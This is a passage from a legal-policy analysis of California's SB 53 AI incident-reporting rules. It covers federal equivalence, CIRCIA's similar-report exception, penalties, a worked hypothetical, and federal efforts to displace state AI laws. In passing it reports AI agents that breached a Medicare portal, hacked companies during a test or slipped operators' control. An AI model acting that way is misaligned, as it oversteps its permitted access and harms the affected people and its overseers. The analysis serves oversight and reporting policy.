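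But *Key Practices* leaves out some of the worst events on California's list. A control incident must involve an "uninstructed" action by an AI agent, which excludes actions directed by an operator or an attacker. If a terrorist got around a model's safeguards and used its expert advice to make a chemical weapon that killed sixty people, California would require a report, but this would not be a control incident because the model did what the terrorist asked. A spy's theft of model weights would not be one either, because the AI system must be the source of a control incident, not its target.

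The guidance also focuses on agents working on long tasks with little supervision, especially in training and evaluation, though its definition of a control incident includes ordinary use. It leaves severity scoring to future work, but an official would want to know how serious an incident must be before the company should notify anyone.

The guidance is more demanding than SB 53 on content. According to Hoefer, it calls for preserving evidence, analyzing root causes and preparing after-action reports, and it creates channels for sharing information with the three agencies. To pass the timing test, its ninth practice, "Notify Government", would have to call for notice within roughly 15 days, and within 24 hours when lives are at risk.

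The federal agencies could fix most of this without new legislation. A second version of *Key Practices* that covered stolen weights and catastrophic misuse, with definite deadlines, might well be substantially equivalent. Another federal project could fill the same gaps. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's AI task force said developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, and then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force's statement is too vague to designate, but the process could be a better candidate than *Key Practices* if the government published it as written guidance.

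#### The Accord and the June framework

The Accord fails the test mainly because it isn't about incident reporting. Fischer and Presta describe it as committing its signatories to four layers of controls and audits. Audits could reveal incidents that a company had missed, but a commitment to audits doesn't specify which incidents the company must report, to whom or by when.

The Accord also has the wrong legal form for Cal OES to designate, because it is an agreement between companies and the White House. The standards due in January would have an acceptable form if a federal agency published them as guidance, but the official would still have to check whether they included incident reporting. The administration has given little reason to expect a strict reporting rule. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice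 president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The June framework poses a different problem because the government has kept its terms secret. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that many details of the process were confidential, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The June order itself concerns access to models before release, which is a form of testing, but the framework could also require companies to report incidents, perhaps even promptly and in detail. Nobody outside the process can tell, so the official can't fairly judge it weaker than California's rule or equal to it.

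### CIRCIA's own exception for similar reports

When Congress wrote CIRCIA, it faced much the same question as California, because many companies already had to report cyber incidents to a federal regulator and a new duty would make them report again. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultancy's account of recent federal discussions, explains that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

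CIRCIA excuses a company from reporting to CISA if a law, regulation or contract already requires it to report "substantially similar" information to another federal agency within a substantially similar time. The exception applies only once CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a way of sharing the reports.

Under its 2024 proposal, CISA would generally treat information as substantially similar if it was functionally equivalent to the information required on CISA's own form. The timing would qualify if the other agency received the report early enough to pass it on before CISA's deadline. CISA would also publish a list of its agreements so that companies could see which reports counted.

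Federal banking regulators, for example, require a bank to notify them of a serious computer incident within 36 hours, which leaves time to forward the notice to CISA within 72 hours. But they ask for very little detail, so a brief notice would probably lack the content CISA requires. The bank would still have to send CISA a fuller report unless its regulator began asking for more.

An official at Cal OES could borrow much of this. The comparison of information is concrete, because the official can do it with the two forms side by side. The timing rule is sensible, because it depends on when the government that needs the report will have it. A published list of accepted standards would save developers from guessing which ones qualify.

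But CIRCIA accepts only reports that a company is already obliged to make, while California can accept voluntary guidance. CIRCIA also ensures that CISA gets the information, whereas a federal standard can qualify under SB 53 even if California never sees a report. Cal OES could still negotiate a sharing agreement before designating a standard. SB 53 does not require one, and a developer might object that the agency was adding a requirement the Legislature had chosen to leave out. But the act gives Cal OES discretion over whether to designate a standard, and using that discretion to learn about catastrophes in California seems reasonable.

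CIRCIA's exception is more useful as a model for wording than as a guide to practice, because no company can use it until the final rule takes effect. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). If CISA signs agreements with other regulators in 2027, California will be able to see how "substantially similar" is applied to requirements with different forms and deadlines.

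### Whether to accept voluntary or secret standards

There is a reasonable case for accepting voluntary guidance, because SB 53 expressly allows it and the guidance becomes binding on any developer that chooses to use it. Guidance is also quicker to write than a statute. The three agencies published *Key Practices* within weeks of a series of incidents, while the rule under CIRCIA has taken more than four years and still isn't in force.

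Federal agencies may also get more candid reports. Hoefer points out that a candid report can describe what failed and what engineers knew at the time, information that helps prevent the next incident but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company may tell a technical agency more than it would tell a state whose attorney general can sue it. NIST and the NSA can probably also make better use of the technical detail than a state can.

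Companies' voluntary reporting, however, has been uneven. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked about it. Anthropic, by contrast, reported the visa applications to the government itself. These episodes are weak evidence of how companies would behave under a designated standard, because none of the companies had elected one, but they suggest that an official should insist on definite deadlines.

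California's present leaders are unlikely to accept a voluntary federal standard as equivalent. In the November announcement, the Governor's office contrasted its plan for required standards and mandatory oversight with the voluntary approach that has predominated in Washington. A designation that sent reports of serious incidents to Washington without copies to California would also work against SB 53's purpose of gathering evidence. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to ensure that government receives sufficient information on such incidents.

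The case against voluntary guidance is strongest when the guidance is vague or when California would no longer see the reports. Cal OES could address both problems by choosing a document with definite terms and arranging to receive copies of the reports, so it should not reject voluntary guidance outright.

Secret standards are much harder to defend, because California's own reporting rule is public. Supporters could argue that publishing the exact events the government watches for might help an adversary stay below the threshold, or reveal what the newest models can do. They could add that Cal OES already keeps incident reports confidential, but that confidentiality covers the reports and not the rule that requires them.

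A secret rule would probably also fail at the procedural stage. Cal OES has to show the public what it proposes to adopt, and nobody could comment usefully on whether an unseen document matched section 22757.13. OAL would have trouble finding that developers could understand the rule, particularly small developers that had never taken part in the federal process. If Cal OES adopted the rule anyway, the attorney general would have to prove in court that a company had failed to meet a standard the federal government might refuse to produce.

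The federal government could publish only the reporting rule, including the list of incidents, the deadlines and what each report must contain, and keep its model tests and threat assessments classified. Cal OES could then designate the published rule.

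## How a developer elects a federal standard and what it risks

If Cal OES designates a federal standard, nothing changes for a frontier developer until it chooses to use that standard. The developer makes this choice by sending the state one notice, and can reverse it at any time. But a developer that has chosen the federal standard can violate California law by missing a federal deadline, even if its report would have been early under California's own rule.

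### Declaring, reporting and withdrawing

The developer starts by sending Cal OES a declaration of intent. SB 53 doesn't prescribe the declaration's form or contents. Cal OES's reporting portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists only two kinds of submission, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, so the agency would have to add a third or accept a letter. A careful developer would name the designated document and its version, since Cal OES may designate more than one.

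The protection begins only "after" the declaration. If a developer discovers an incident on Monday and files its declaration on Wednesday, the state deadline has already started to run. The act doesn't address that situation, so the developer would be wise to report the incident to Cal OES as usual.

The declaration could become public because SB 53's exemption from the public records law doesn't mention declarations. Unless another exemption applied, a journalist could find out from Cal OES which companies had stopped reporting to the state.

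After declaring, the developer reports to whichever federal authority the standard names, by the federal deadline. This replaces both California's 15-day report and its 24-hour disclosure of imminent dangers, since section 22757.13 contains both duties. The change could matter in an emergency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gives the example of a developer that detects its model has helped to develop a bioweapon. Legislative staff expected the developer to alert law enforcement, which could respond faster than Cal OES, and then still report to Cal OES within 15 days. A federal standard might instead send the urgent notice to a technical agency in Washington. SB 53 would then no longer require the developer to call the police in the city at risk, though any sensible company would still do so.

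A developer returns to state reporting by notifying Cal OES that it is withdrawing its declaration. It doesn't have to give a reason or advance notice, and the act doesn't limit how often the developer may switch.

The law is less clear about what a withdrawal ends. Under California's enacted text, the developer counts as compliant "until" it withdraws or Cal OES revokes the designation, but the provision that makes failing the federal standard a violation has no end point. If that provision is read literally, a developer could violate California law by ignoring the federal standard years after withdrawing. A court would very probably reject that reading, since the two provisions work as a pair and the developer would by then owe its reports to the state again. But a withdrawal probably wouldn't erase an earlier violation. Otherwise a developer that missed a federal deadline could withdraw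 the next day and fall back on California's 15-day deadline.

### What "to the extent" means

A developer "deemed in compliance" counts as having done what section 22757.13 requires, even though it has sent Cal OES nothing. SB 53 also deems a developer to have complied with the transparency report requirement if it includes the required information in a longer document, such as the "system card" many companies publish with a new model. The Legislature did not qualify that rule, but for federal standards it added that the developer is compliant only "to the extent that" it meets the standard.

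Those words clearly cover partial performance. A developer that reports four incidents to the federal agency and hides a fifth complies only for the four it reported.

The federal-equivalence provisions are less clear about gaps in the standard itself. A federal standard can be "substantially" equivalent and still omit some incidents on California's list. A developer could argue that once it has met every federal requirement, it has no further duty to California. It could add that Cal OES accepted the gap when it designated the standard, and that having to check every incident against two lists would save a company little work.

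The state duty seems more likely to survive for incidents that the federal standard doesn't cover, because a developer can't meet a standard for an incident outside its scope. The act also requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and the Legislature described timely reporting of critical safety incidents to the government as "essential". On the developer's reading, a company could lawfully tell no government at all about an incident on California's list. Cal OES could reduce the doubt by stating in the designation which incidents developers must still report to the state.

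### Penalties

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but only from a large frontier developer. That maximum is less than 0.2% of the combined annual revenue of such a developer and its affiliates.

Failing to meet an elected federal standard is "a violation of this chapter", but SB 53 doesn't penalize every violation of the chapter. The penalty section, which Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) reproduces, covers four failures:

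- failing to publish or transmit a required document
- making a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits
- failing to report an incident "as required by Section 22757.13"
- failing to comply with the developer's own safety framework

To win a penalty for a missed federal deadline, the attorney general would have to show that it is one of the violations listed. The most natural fit is failure to report an incident as section 22757.13 requires. That section also contains the rules on federal standards, so a developer that has elected one arguably reports "as required" only if it meets the federal deadline. The developer could answer that the section's only reporting duty is the ordinary one, with its 15-day and 24-hour limits, and that the Legislature used different words for failures to meet a federal standard. The attorney general probably has the better argument, because otherwise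 the Legislature would have created a violation with little practical consequence. Still, courts are often reluctant to read penalty provisions broadly, and no court seems to have interpreted this one.

The fit is worse when the developer fails to meet a federal standard that has nothing to do with reporting. A developer violates the act by failing to meet "the standards of" the designated document, and those words aren't limited to its reporting standards. The federal guidance published in October 2026, for example, also calls for preserving evidence and analyzing root causes. If Cal OES designated a document like that in full, a developer that reported on time but kept poor records could violate California law. It would be hard to describe poor record-keeping as a failure to report an incident, so there might be no penalty. Cal OES could try to avoid the problem by designating only the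 reporting provisions.

A large developer can also increase its legal exposure through its safety framework. If the framework promises a federal report within 72 hours, a late report violates both the framework and the federal standard. The attorney general could then allege two of the listed failures, and the act doesn't define what counts as one violation.

Smaller frontier developers can also elect a federal standard. If they fail to meet it, they violate SB 53 but don't face its civil penalties. The attorney general might instead sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws and allows injunctions and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer would object that the Legislature deliberately spared smaller companies from penalties, although SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law.

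### A hypothetical example

Suppose Cal OES has designated a federal standard that gives developers 72 hours from discovery to report an incident to a federal agency. A large frontier developer filed its declaration in January. At 9 a.m. on March 1, the developer discovers that operators lost control of a model running warehouse equipment, and the equipment broke a worker's arm. The equipment is now off and nobody is in imminent danger, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply. Both California law and the federal standard require a report.

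The federal report is due by 9 a.m. on March 4, but California's ordinary deadline would be March 16. The company's engineers and lawyers take until March 10 to agree on what happened. A report to Cal OES that day would have been six days early without the declaration, but because of the declaration the company is six days late and has violated the California act.

| What the company does | If it made no declaration | If its declaration is in force |
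|---|---|---|
| Reports only to the federal agency, by the March 4 deadline | Violates the act once March 16 passes | Complies |
| Reports only to the federal agency, on March 10 | Violates the act once March 16 passes | Violates the act; penalty likely to be available |
| Reports only to Cal OES, on March 10 | Complies | Violates the act; penalty open to dispute |
| Reports to both, on March 10 | Complies | Violates the act; penalty open to dispute |

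A developer that misses the federal deadline should therefore send Cal OES a report by March 16. Telling the right state agency within the ordinary state deadline gives the company a respectable defense against the penalty, though it doesn't cure the violation. If the company reports only to the federal agency, and late, it has met neither deadline.

An extension from the federal agency would help only if the designated standard allowed one. If the agency chose to overlook the delay, the company would still have missed the deadline.

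Now suppose the company also discovers on March 1 that an employee altered another model's weights without permission, and that a patient was injured after a clinic followed the altered model's advice. California's list includes unauthorized changes to model weights that result in bodily injury. The federal standard covers intrusions by outsiders but not by employees, a gap that Cal OES thought too small to prevent designation.

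The company probably still has to report to Cal OES by March 16, even though it complies with the federal standard, because "to the extent" limits the protection to what that standard covers. On the reading more favorable to developers, it doesn't have to report to anyone. But the state form requires only four pieces of information, and a company would be unwise to risk a penalty of up to $1 million to avoid filling it in.

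After electing the federal standard, then, the company still has to check incidents against California's definition, and it may have two deadlines to track.

### What each side gains and loses

Electing a federal standard may only slightly reduce the number of reports a developer has to file, although that reduction is supposed to be the main benefit. Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect, a developer covered by both of them and by California's might have to report one incident to five authorities: a federal agency, Cal OES, New York's office and two Illinois agencies. A federal standard that dealt only with incident reporting would remove just Cal OES, because New York would still require its own copy and Illinois wouldn't accept the standard.

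A developer might also prefer that one fewer government have an account of the incident. But California's public records exemption covers reports submitted to Cal OES under section 22757.13. Federal disclosure law would govern a report held by a federal agency, and might protect it less.

In return, the developer in the example gives up twelve days of reporting time. That matters less if New York and Illinois already require it to report within 72 hours. The more serious drawback is that it becomes liable in California if it fails to follow a text that federal officials wrote, perhaps only as advice. A company that has to file a federal report anyway has a modest reason to accept that liability. A company choosing between California's rule and voluntary federal guidance has very little reason to, unless it strongly prefers to discuss sensitive incidents with federal security agencies.

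California would lose direct notice of incidents unless it had arranged to receive copies of the reports. This loss could become more serious if the Legislature follows the November recommendations from the Governor's office, which include letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Officials could hardly order a shutdown over an incident that only a federal agency knew about.

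Reports from the public would not fill the gap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced SB 53's reporting system to expert advice that states should combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. Members of the public could still write to Cal OES, but they rarely know what happened inside a company, and the agency doesn't have to review what they send.

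The annual public summary, due from January 2027, would also become less informative, because it covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The first summary should be unaffected, since no designation will be in force by then. In later years, a fall in the number of incidents could mean that models had become safer or that more companies were reporting to the federal government. Readers couldn't tell which unless Cal OES also published the number of declarations in force. If only one or two developers still reported to the state, the agency might find it hard to describe their incidents without revealing who they were. The attorney general's annual summary of whistleblower reports, also due from January 2027, would continue, but it couldn't replace a count of incidents.

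Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will provide real-world evidence for federal policy, but missing reports would weaken that evidence. The evidence may already be thin. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, regards its failure to cover OpenAI's hack as a mistake. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators.

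For that reason, California could also gain from the federal route. If Cal OES designated a standard with a broader definition of an incident, a developer that elected it would have to report events below California's threshold, perhaps including a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Failing to report such an event would violate California law, even though a developer that stayed with the state rule would not have to report it. Government as a whole might then learn of more incidents, though Cal OES might receive fewer reports directly.

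## What the December 2025 order set in motion

SB 53's equivalence clause lets California decide whether a federal standard can replace its own, but the Trump administration has tried to displace state AI laws with or without the states' agreement. On December 11, 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he objected to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard, and told federal officials to act against the most onerous state laws until that standard exists.

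The order doesn't invalidate any state law. A president can direct federal officials, but he can displace state law by executive order only if Congress has authorized it, and the order doesn't identify a statute that does. It relies instead on means such as lawsuits and grant conditions, which might eventually weaken or defeat a state law. Section 9 also specifies that the order creates no right enforceable in court. A developer that failed to report an incident to Cal OES couldn't use the order as a defense.

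### Seven instructions and their deadlines

| Section | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| 4 | Secretary of commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Issue a notice denying some broadband money to states with those laws | March 11, 2026 |
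| 5(b) | All federal agencies | Determine whether they can attach similar conditions to other discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce identifies the onerous laws |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs | March 11, 2026 |
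| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a legislative recommendation for a national framework | None |

Much of this depends on the Commerce Department. The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* describes Commerce first identifying particular state laws and then referring them to the task force. The broadband condition applies only to states whose laws Commerce has identified, and the FCC's 90 days don't begin until Commerce has published its findings, so both parts of the order stall if Commerce publishes nothing.

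The task force depends less on Commerce. Section 3 lets it challenge the laws that Commerce identifies, "if appropriate", but doesn't require it to wait for Commerce or limit it to those laws.

### The wording on reporting

Trump's order singles out only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and does not mention SB 53. But section 4 could bring incident reporting into the dispute. It requires Commerce to identify, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force AI companies to "disclose or report information" in ways that violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

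SB 53 compels developers to report information. An official who wanted to list it could also point to the word "may", which seems to let Commerce list a law on a suspicion that it is unconstitutional. However, the order's wording covers only reporting that would violate the Constitution, and whether a short confidential report to a disaster agency does so is for a court to decide. Judges would probably give Commerce's opinion on that question little weight, because interpreting the First Amendment is not the department's job.

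Commerce could also list SB 53 without objecting to incident reporting. The act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and risk assessments, which fit the word "disclose" more naturally than incident reports do. The funding condition applies to a state with an onerous law, not to particular provisions, so California could lose funding over the public disclosures alone.

Besides the laws it must identify, Commerce is supposed to look for onerous laws that conflict with the policy of a minimally burdensome national framework. The order doesn't define "onerous". By any ordinary measure, California's incident report is a light burden, since it is short and the events that trigger it should be very rare. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is more plausible, because one incident could soon require reports to several state agencies. California can answer that its equivalence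 clause offers a way to reduce duplication, but that answer is weaker when applied to all three states together.

### The missing evaluation

Commerce did not publish its evaluation by the March 11, 2026 deadline. On April 24, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that the evaluation had been due in March. On June 22, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally favors less regulation of business, wrote that Commerce had "yet to publish" either the evaluation or the notice about broadband money. It also wrote that the Justice Department was the only agency to have met its deadline under the order.

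Some online trackers of AI law instead report that the evaluation appeared on March 11 and named SB 53. They are probably wrong, since a group that follows federal regulation closely and sympathizes with the order's aims is unlikely to have missed the document for three months. The trackers may have mistaken the deadline for the publication date. What Commerce did after June is less certain, although an official finding that California's main AI safety law was onerous would have been major news.

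Six months after Trump signed the order, no published federal list of onerous laws included SB 53. Any claim that Commerce has "identified" SB 53 would need support from a later document.

Commerce didn't explain the delay in any of these accounts. The task was probably harder than it looked, because naming a law could cost a state federal money and the department would have to defend its reasons in court. The department also faced political pressure over what the evaluation should cover. In a letter released by the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, House members agreed with the president about the danger of a patchwork of state laws and urged the secretary to weigh certain considerations. They described the review as covering state laws' effects on interstate commerce as well as their consistency with the First Amendment. Section 4 doesn't mention interstate commerce, though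 the order elsewhere criticizes state laws that reach beyond state borders.

### The condition on broadband grants

The order threatens to withhold money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with about $42 billion to bring fast internet service to places without it. In 2025 the administration changed the program's rules to favor cheaper technologies, leaving roughly $20 billion that states did not need for building networks. Under section 5(a), a state with an onerous AI law would lose only its share of this money, which the order calls "non-deployment funds", and would keep its funding for building networks.

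The condition would work in three steps. Commerce would first identify a state's law as onerous. It would then issue a policy notice making any state with such a law ineligible for non-deployment funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Finally, it would refuse the money to a state that kept its law. As of June 22, Commerce had not taken either of the first two steps.

If it does, a state would have good grounds to sue. Congress can attach conditions to federal money, but under Supreme Court precedent the conditions must be clear and must relate to the purpose of the spending. An agency also needs authority from Congress to add its own conditions, and the law that created BEAD is about internet access. To meet this objection, the order requires the notice to describe how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks.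 That connection is very weak for incident reporting, because it is hard to see how requiring AI companies to tell Cal OES about deaths resulting from the theft of a model would make a rural fiber line less useful.

Section 5(b) is broader and has received less attention. Agencies must determine whether they can reserve discretionary grants for states that have no conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant lasts. If California signed such an agreement covering SB 53, the incident reporting duty would remain law, but the state attorney general could not seek penalties for violating it. This would nearly suspend the duty without a court ruling or an act of Congress.

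Any state law that the task force has "challenged" could trigger the grant condition. A state could therefore face the condition because the Justice Department has sued it, even if the suit is weak and no judge has ruled. But the order only requires the agencies to assess whether they may impose such conditions, and each would need to find authority in the laws governing its own grants.

Neither funding condition would change what a developer has to do. If California lost broadband money but kept SB 53, every frontier developer would still have to report incidents to the state.

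### The AI Litigation Task Force

Attorney General Pam Bondi established the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the memo that created it, mostly restates the order. The attorney general or a designee chairs the group, and the associate attorney general is vice chair. Other members come from the department's leadership offices, the Civil Division, and the Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the government in the Supreme Court.

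Some of the department's lawyers now have the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, but their task force has no legal powers that the department lacked before. The federal government could already sue a state whose law it considered preempted, as it did over Arizona's immigration law.

The order suggests two main grounds for suing over state AI laws: they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, and existing federal regulations preempt them. It also allows suits against laws that are "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, reads this as permission to use any other legal basis the Justice Department can come up with. The attorney general's judgment determines only whether the department sues, since a court still has to decide whether the state law is unlawful.

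The department can take part in a dispute over a state law by bringing its own suit, by intervening in a private company's suit as a party with its own claims, or by filing a statement of interest, which gives the judge the government's views without making the department a party. In the two AI cases where its involvement is well documented, it intervened in one and filed a statement of interest in the other, both times in support of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

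#### Colorado

On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department intervened in *xAI v. Weiser*, a suit against Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the department's Civil Rights Division, called it the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case, according to Fox News.

Colorado's law, which was due to take effect in June, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The department argued that the law itself caused discrimination and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts to this claim. The first is the allegation that the law would compel developers to discriminate by protected characteristics such as race or sex. The reasoning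 is that a developer whose system approved fewer loans for one group might have to adjust the results by group to avoid liability.

Second, the law exempted AI systems used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the government saw this exemption as permission to treat people differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires.

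It isn't clear how far the task force was responsible for the department's intervention. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement didn't mention the task force, and that its complaint didn't address effects on interstate commerce, the first ground for challenge listed in the order. Still, the order had named Colorado's law, so the firm thought the order could well have led to the intervention.

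No court reached a final ruling on the equal protection theory. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, and the case ended after the state replaced the law. The suit may have hastened the replacement, but Colorado legislators had already postponed the law once, before the department was involved, because they couldn't agree on how to revise it.

The theory would not work against incident reporting. SB 53 doesn't require developers to treat anyone differently by race or sex. It does distinguish between companies by their computing power and revenue, but courts nearly always uphold such economic distinctions if the state has a rational reason for them.

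#### Minnesota

The second case concerned a Minnesota ban on software that turns ordinary photographs of people into realistic fake nudes. The state enacted the ban on May 7, 2026, with one legislator opposed, and it was to take effect on August 1. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's litigation page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the ban restricted speech based on its content and covered too much lawful speech. On July 31, the judge refused to issue an emergency order blocking the law.

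In mid-August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest backing xAI's challenge, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The department took no position on whether the judge should grant the preliminary injunction xAI sought, which would have blocked Minnesota's law during the lawsuit.

On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank denied the injunction. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his reasoning that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted faster. xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. Frank also found that the balance of harms and the public interest favored Minnesota "steeply", but he did not discuss whether the law was likely to violate the First Amendment. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification'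 ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) called the ruling a defeat for the Justice Department too. That is a fair description of the politics, but the department hadn't asked for the injunction, and Frank didn't reject its view of the Constitution.

xAI appealed the same day and soon did better. On October 2 the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* also covered the decision, which reportedly consisted of one sentence and gave no reasons.

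The hold shows that a company can stop a state AI law fairly quickly, even after a judge has criticized the company for delay. But it gives very little guidance on incident reporting. The court gave no reasons, so the order doesn't show how it sees the First Amendment, and the Eighth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois. The laws are also quite different, since Minnesota's restricts what images people can make with a product, while SB 53 requires a company to give the government facts about a disaster.

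#### No known suit over incident reporting

Neither the Justice Department nor any developer appears to have sued over SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois law. This is an inference from the lack of any reported suit as of early December 2026. It is fairly safe because a case against SB 53 would attract wide coverage, but a complaint filed in the past few days could have gone unnoticed.

The states have not acted as if they expected to lose. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump warned them against it. New York and Illinois completed their frontier AI laws while the order was in effect.

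### The Justice Department's second task force

On November 5, 2026, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, using the administration's new term for AI. Its purpose is much wider than the first task force's. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it will pursue foreign states, criminal gangs, and people or companies that use AI for fraud, and that it will set priorities and write rules for prosecuting AI crimes. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes its job as coordinating both criminal and civil enforcement.

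The new group also absorbs the AI Litigation Task Force, according to an internal memo of October 13 from Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, which the news site Nextgov obtained and Stanciuc cites. The work of challenging state laws therefore continues, with some of the same leadership. The January memo had made the associate attorney general vice chair of the task force, and Stanley Woodward, who holds that office, is one of the new group's two leaders.

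The merger probably changes how much attention the department gives to challenging state AI laws, though its legal arguments and its instruction to bring those challenges remain the same. Lawyers whose only assignment was state AI laws now belong to a group that also handles fraud and foreign espionage, and the department hasn't disclosed the group's staff or budget. If senior officials have to choose between prosecuting an AI-assisted bank fraud and suing California over reporting requirements, the fraud will usually look more urgent.

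On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) released the new group's first major publication, guidance for prosecutors on evaluating compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reported that in the nine-page memo the department disclaims any intention to become a "general regulator" of AI but expects companies to detect problems quickly and fix them. The guidance creates no new legal duties and can't preempt state law, but a developer that follows it would build much of the internal monitoring it needs to report incidents to California on time.

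### How likely is a suit over incident reporting?

A suit aimed mainly at incident reporting is fairly unlikely in the near future, judging by the record so far. In both documented cases, the department joined a company's existing challenge to a law that affected what AI systems produce. It has not yet used the arguments the order recommends about interstate commerce or federal preemption, which would fit SB 53 better.

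The department might also need a company to sue first. The order's phrase about compelled reporting rests on the First Amendment, and the speech rights at stake would belong to the developers. Courts have been reluctant to let the federal government sue over private parties' constitutional rights unless Congress has authorized it. Congress has partly done so for discrimination cases, in a civil rights statute that lets the attorney general join certain equal protection suits, but no similar statute exists for reporting duties. The department could bring a preemption claim in its own name, but it would have to identify the federal law that preempts the state's.

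Developers have little reason to sue over incident reporting. In Minnesota, xAI faced $500,000 per violation for a product that can generate millions of images. Under SB 53, a large developer faces up to $1 million for failing to report an event that may never occur, and it can avoid the penalty by filling in a short form. A company that sued would also have to argue publicly against having to tell the authorities that its model had killed someone. Anthropic supported the act, and OpenAI has since asked California for more regulation.

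The administration's demands have also weakened its position. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a separate body led by the director of national intelligence, told AI companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force wants immediate disclosure, while California allows 15 days. The Justice Department's new task force is the department's main link to this body. Its lawyers would find it awkward to argue that reporting is too burdensome while their colleagues were demanding it. They could argue instead that sensitive incidents are a matter for the federal government alone, and that fifty states should not hold descriptions of how a dangerous model escaped. That argument is more respectable, but it would be much stronger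 if a binding federal reporting law existed.

A lawsuit could become more likely as January 1, 2027 approaches, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect, because companies often sue just before a law begins to apply to them. But a company seeking an emergency order in early December would have waited five months since the Illinois law was signed and more than eight since New York's amendments, longer than xAI waited in Minnesota. California could also become a more attractive target if the Legislature adopts the Governor's office's proposals to expand incident reporting and allow emergency shutdown orders. A developer willing to file incident reports might well sue over a power to shut down its main product.

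If a suit comes, incident reporting will more likely be one part of a challenge to a whole act than the reason for the suit. xAI is the most obvious plaintiff, given its record, with the Justice Department joining later. California could lose SB 53's public disclosure rules in such a case but keep incident reporting, because the act provides for the rest to survive if a court strikes down one part.

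## Whether existing federal law already displaces state reporting

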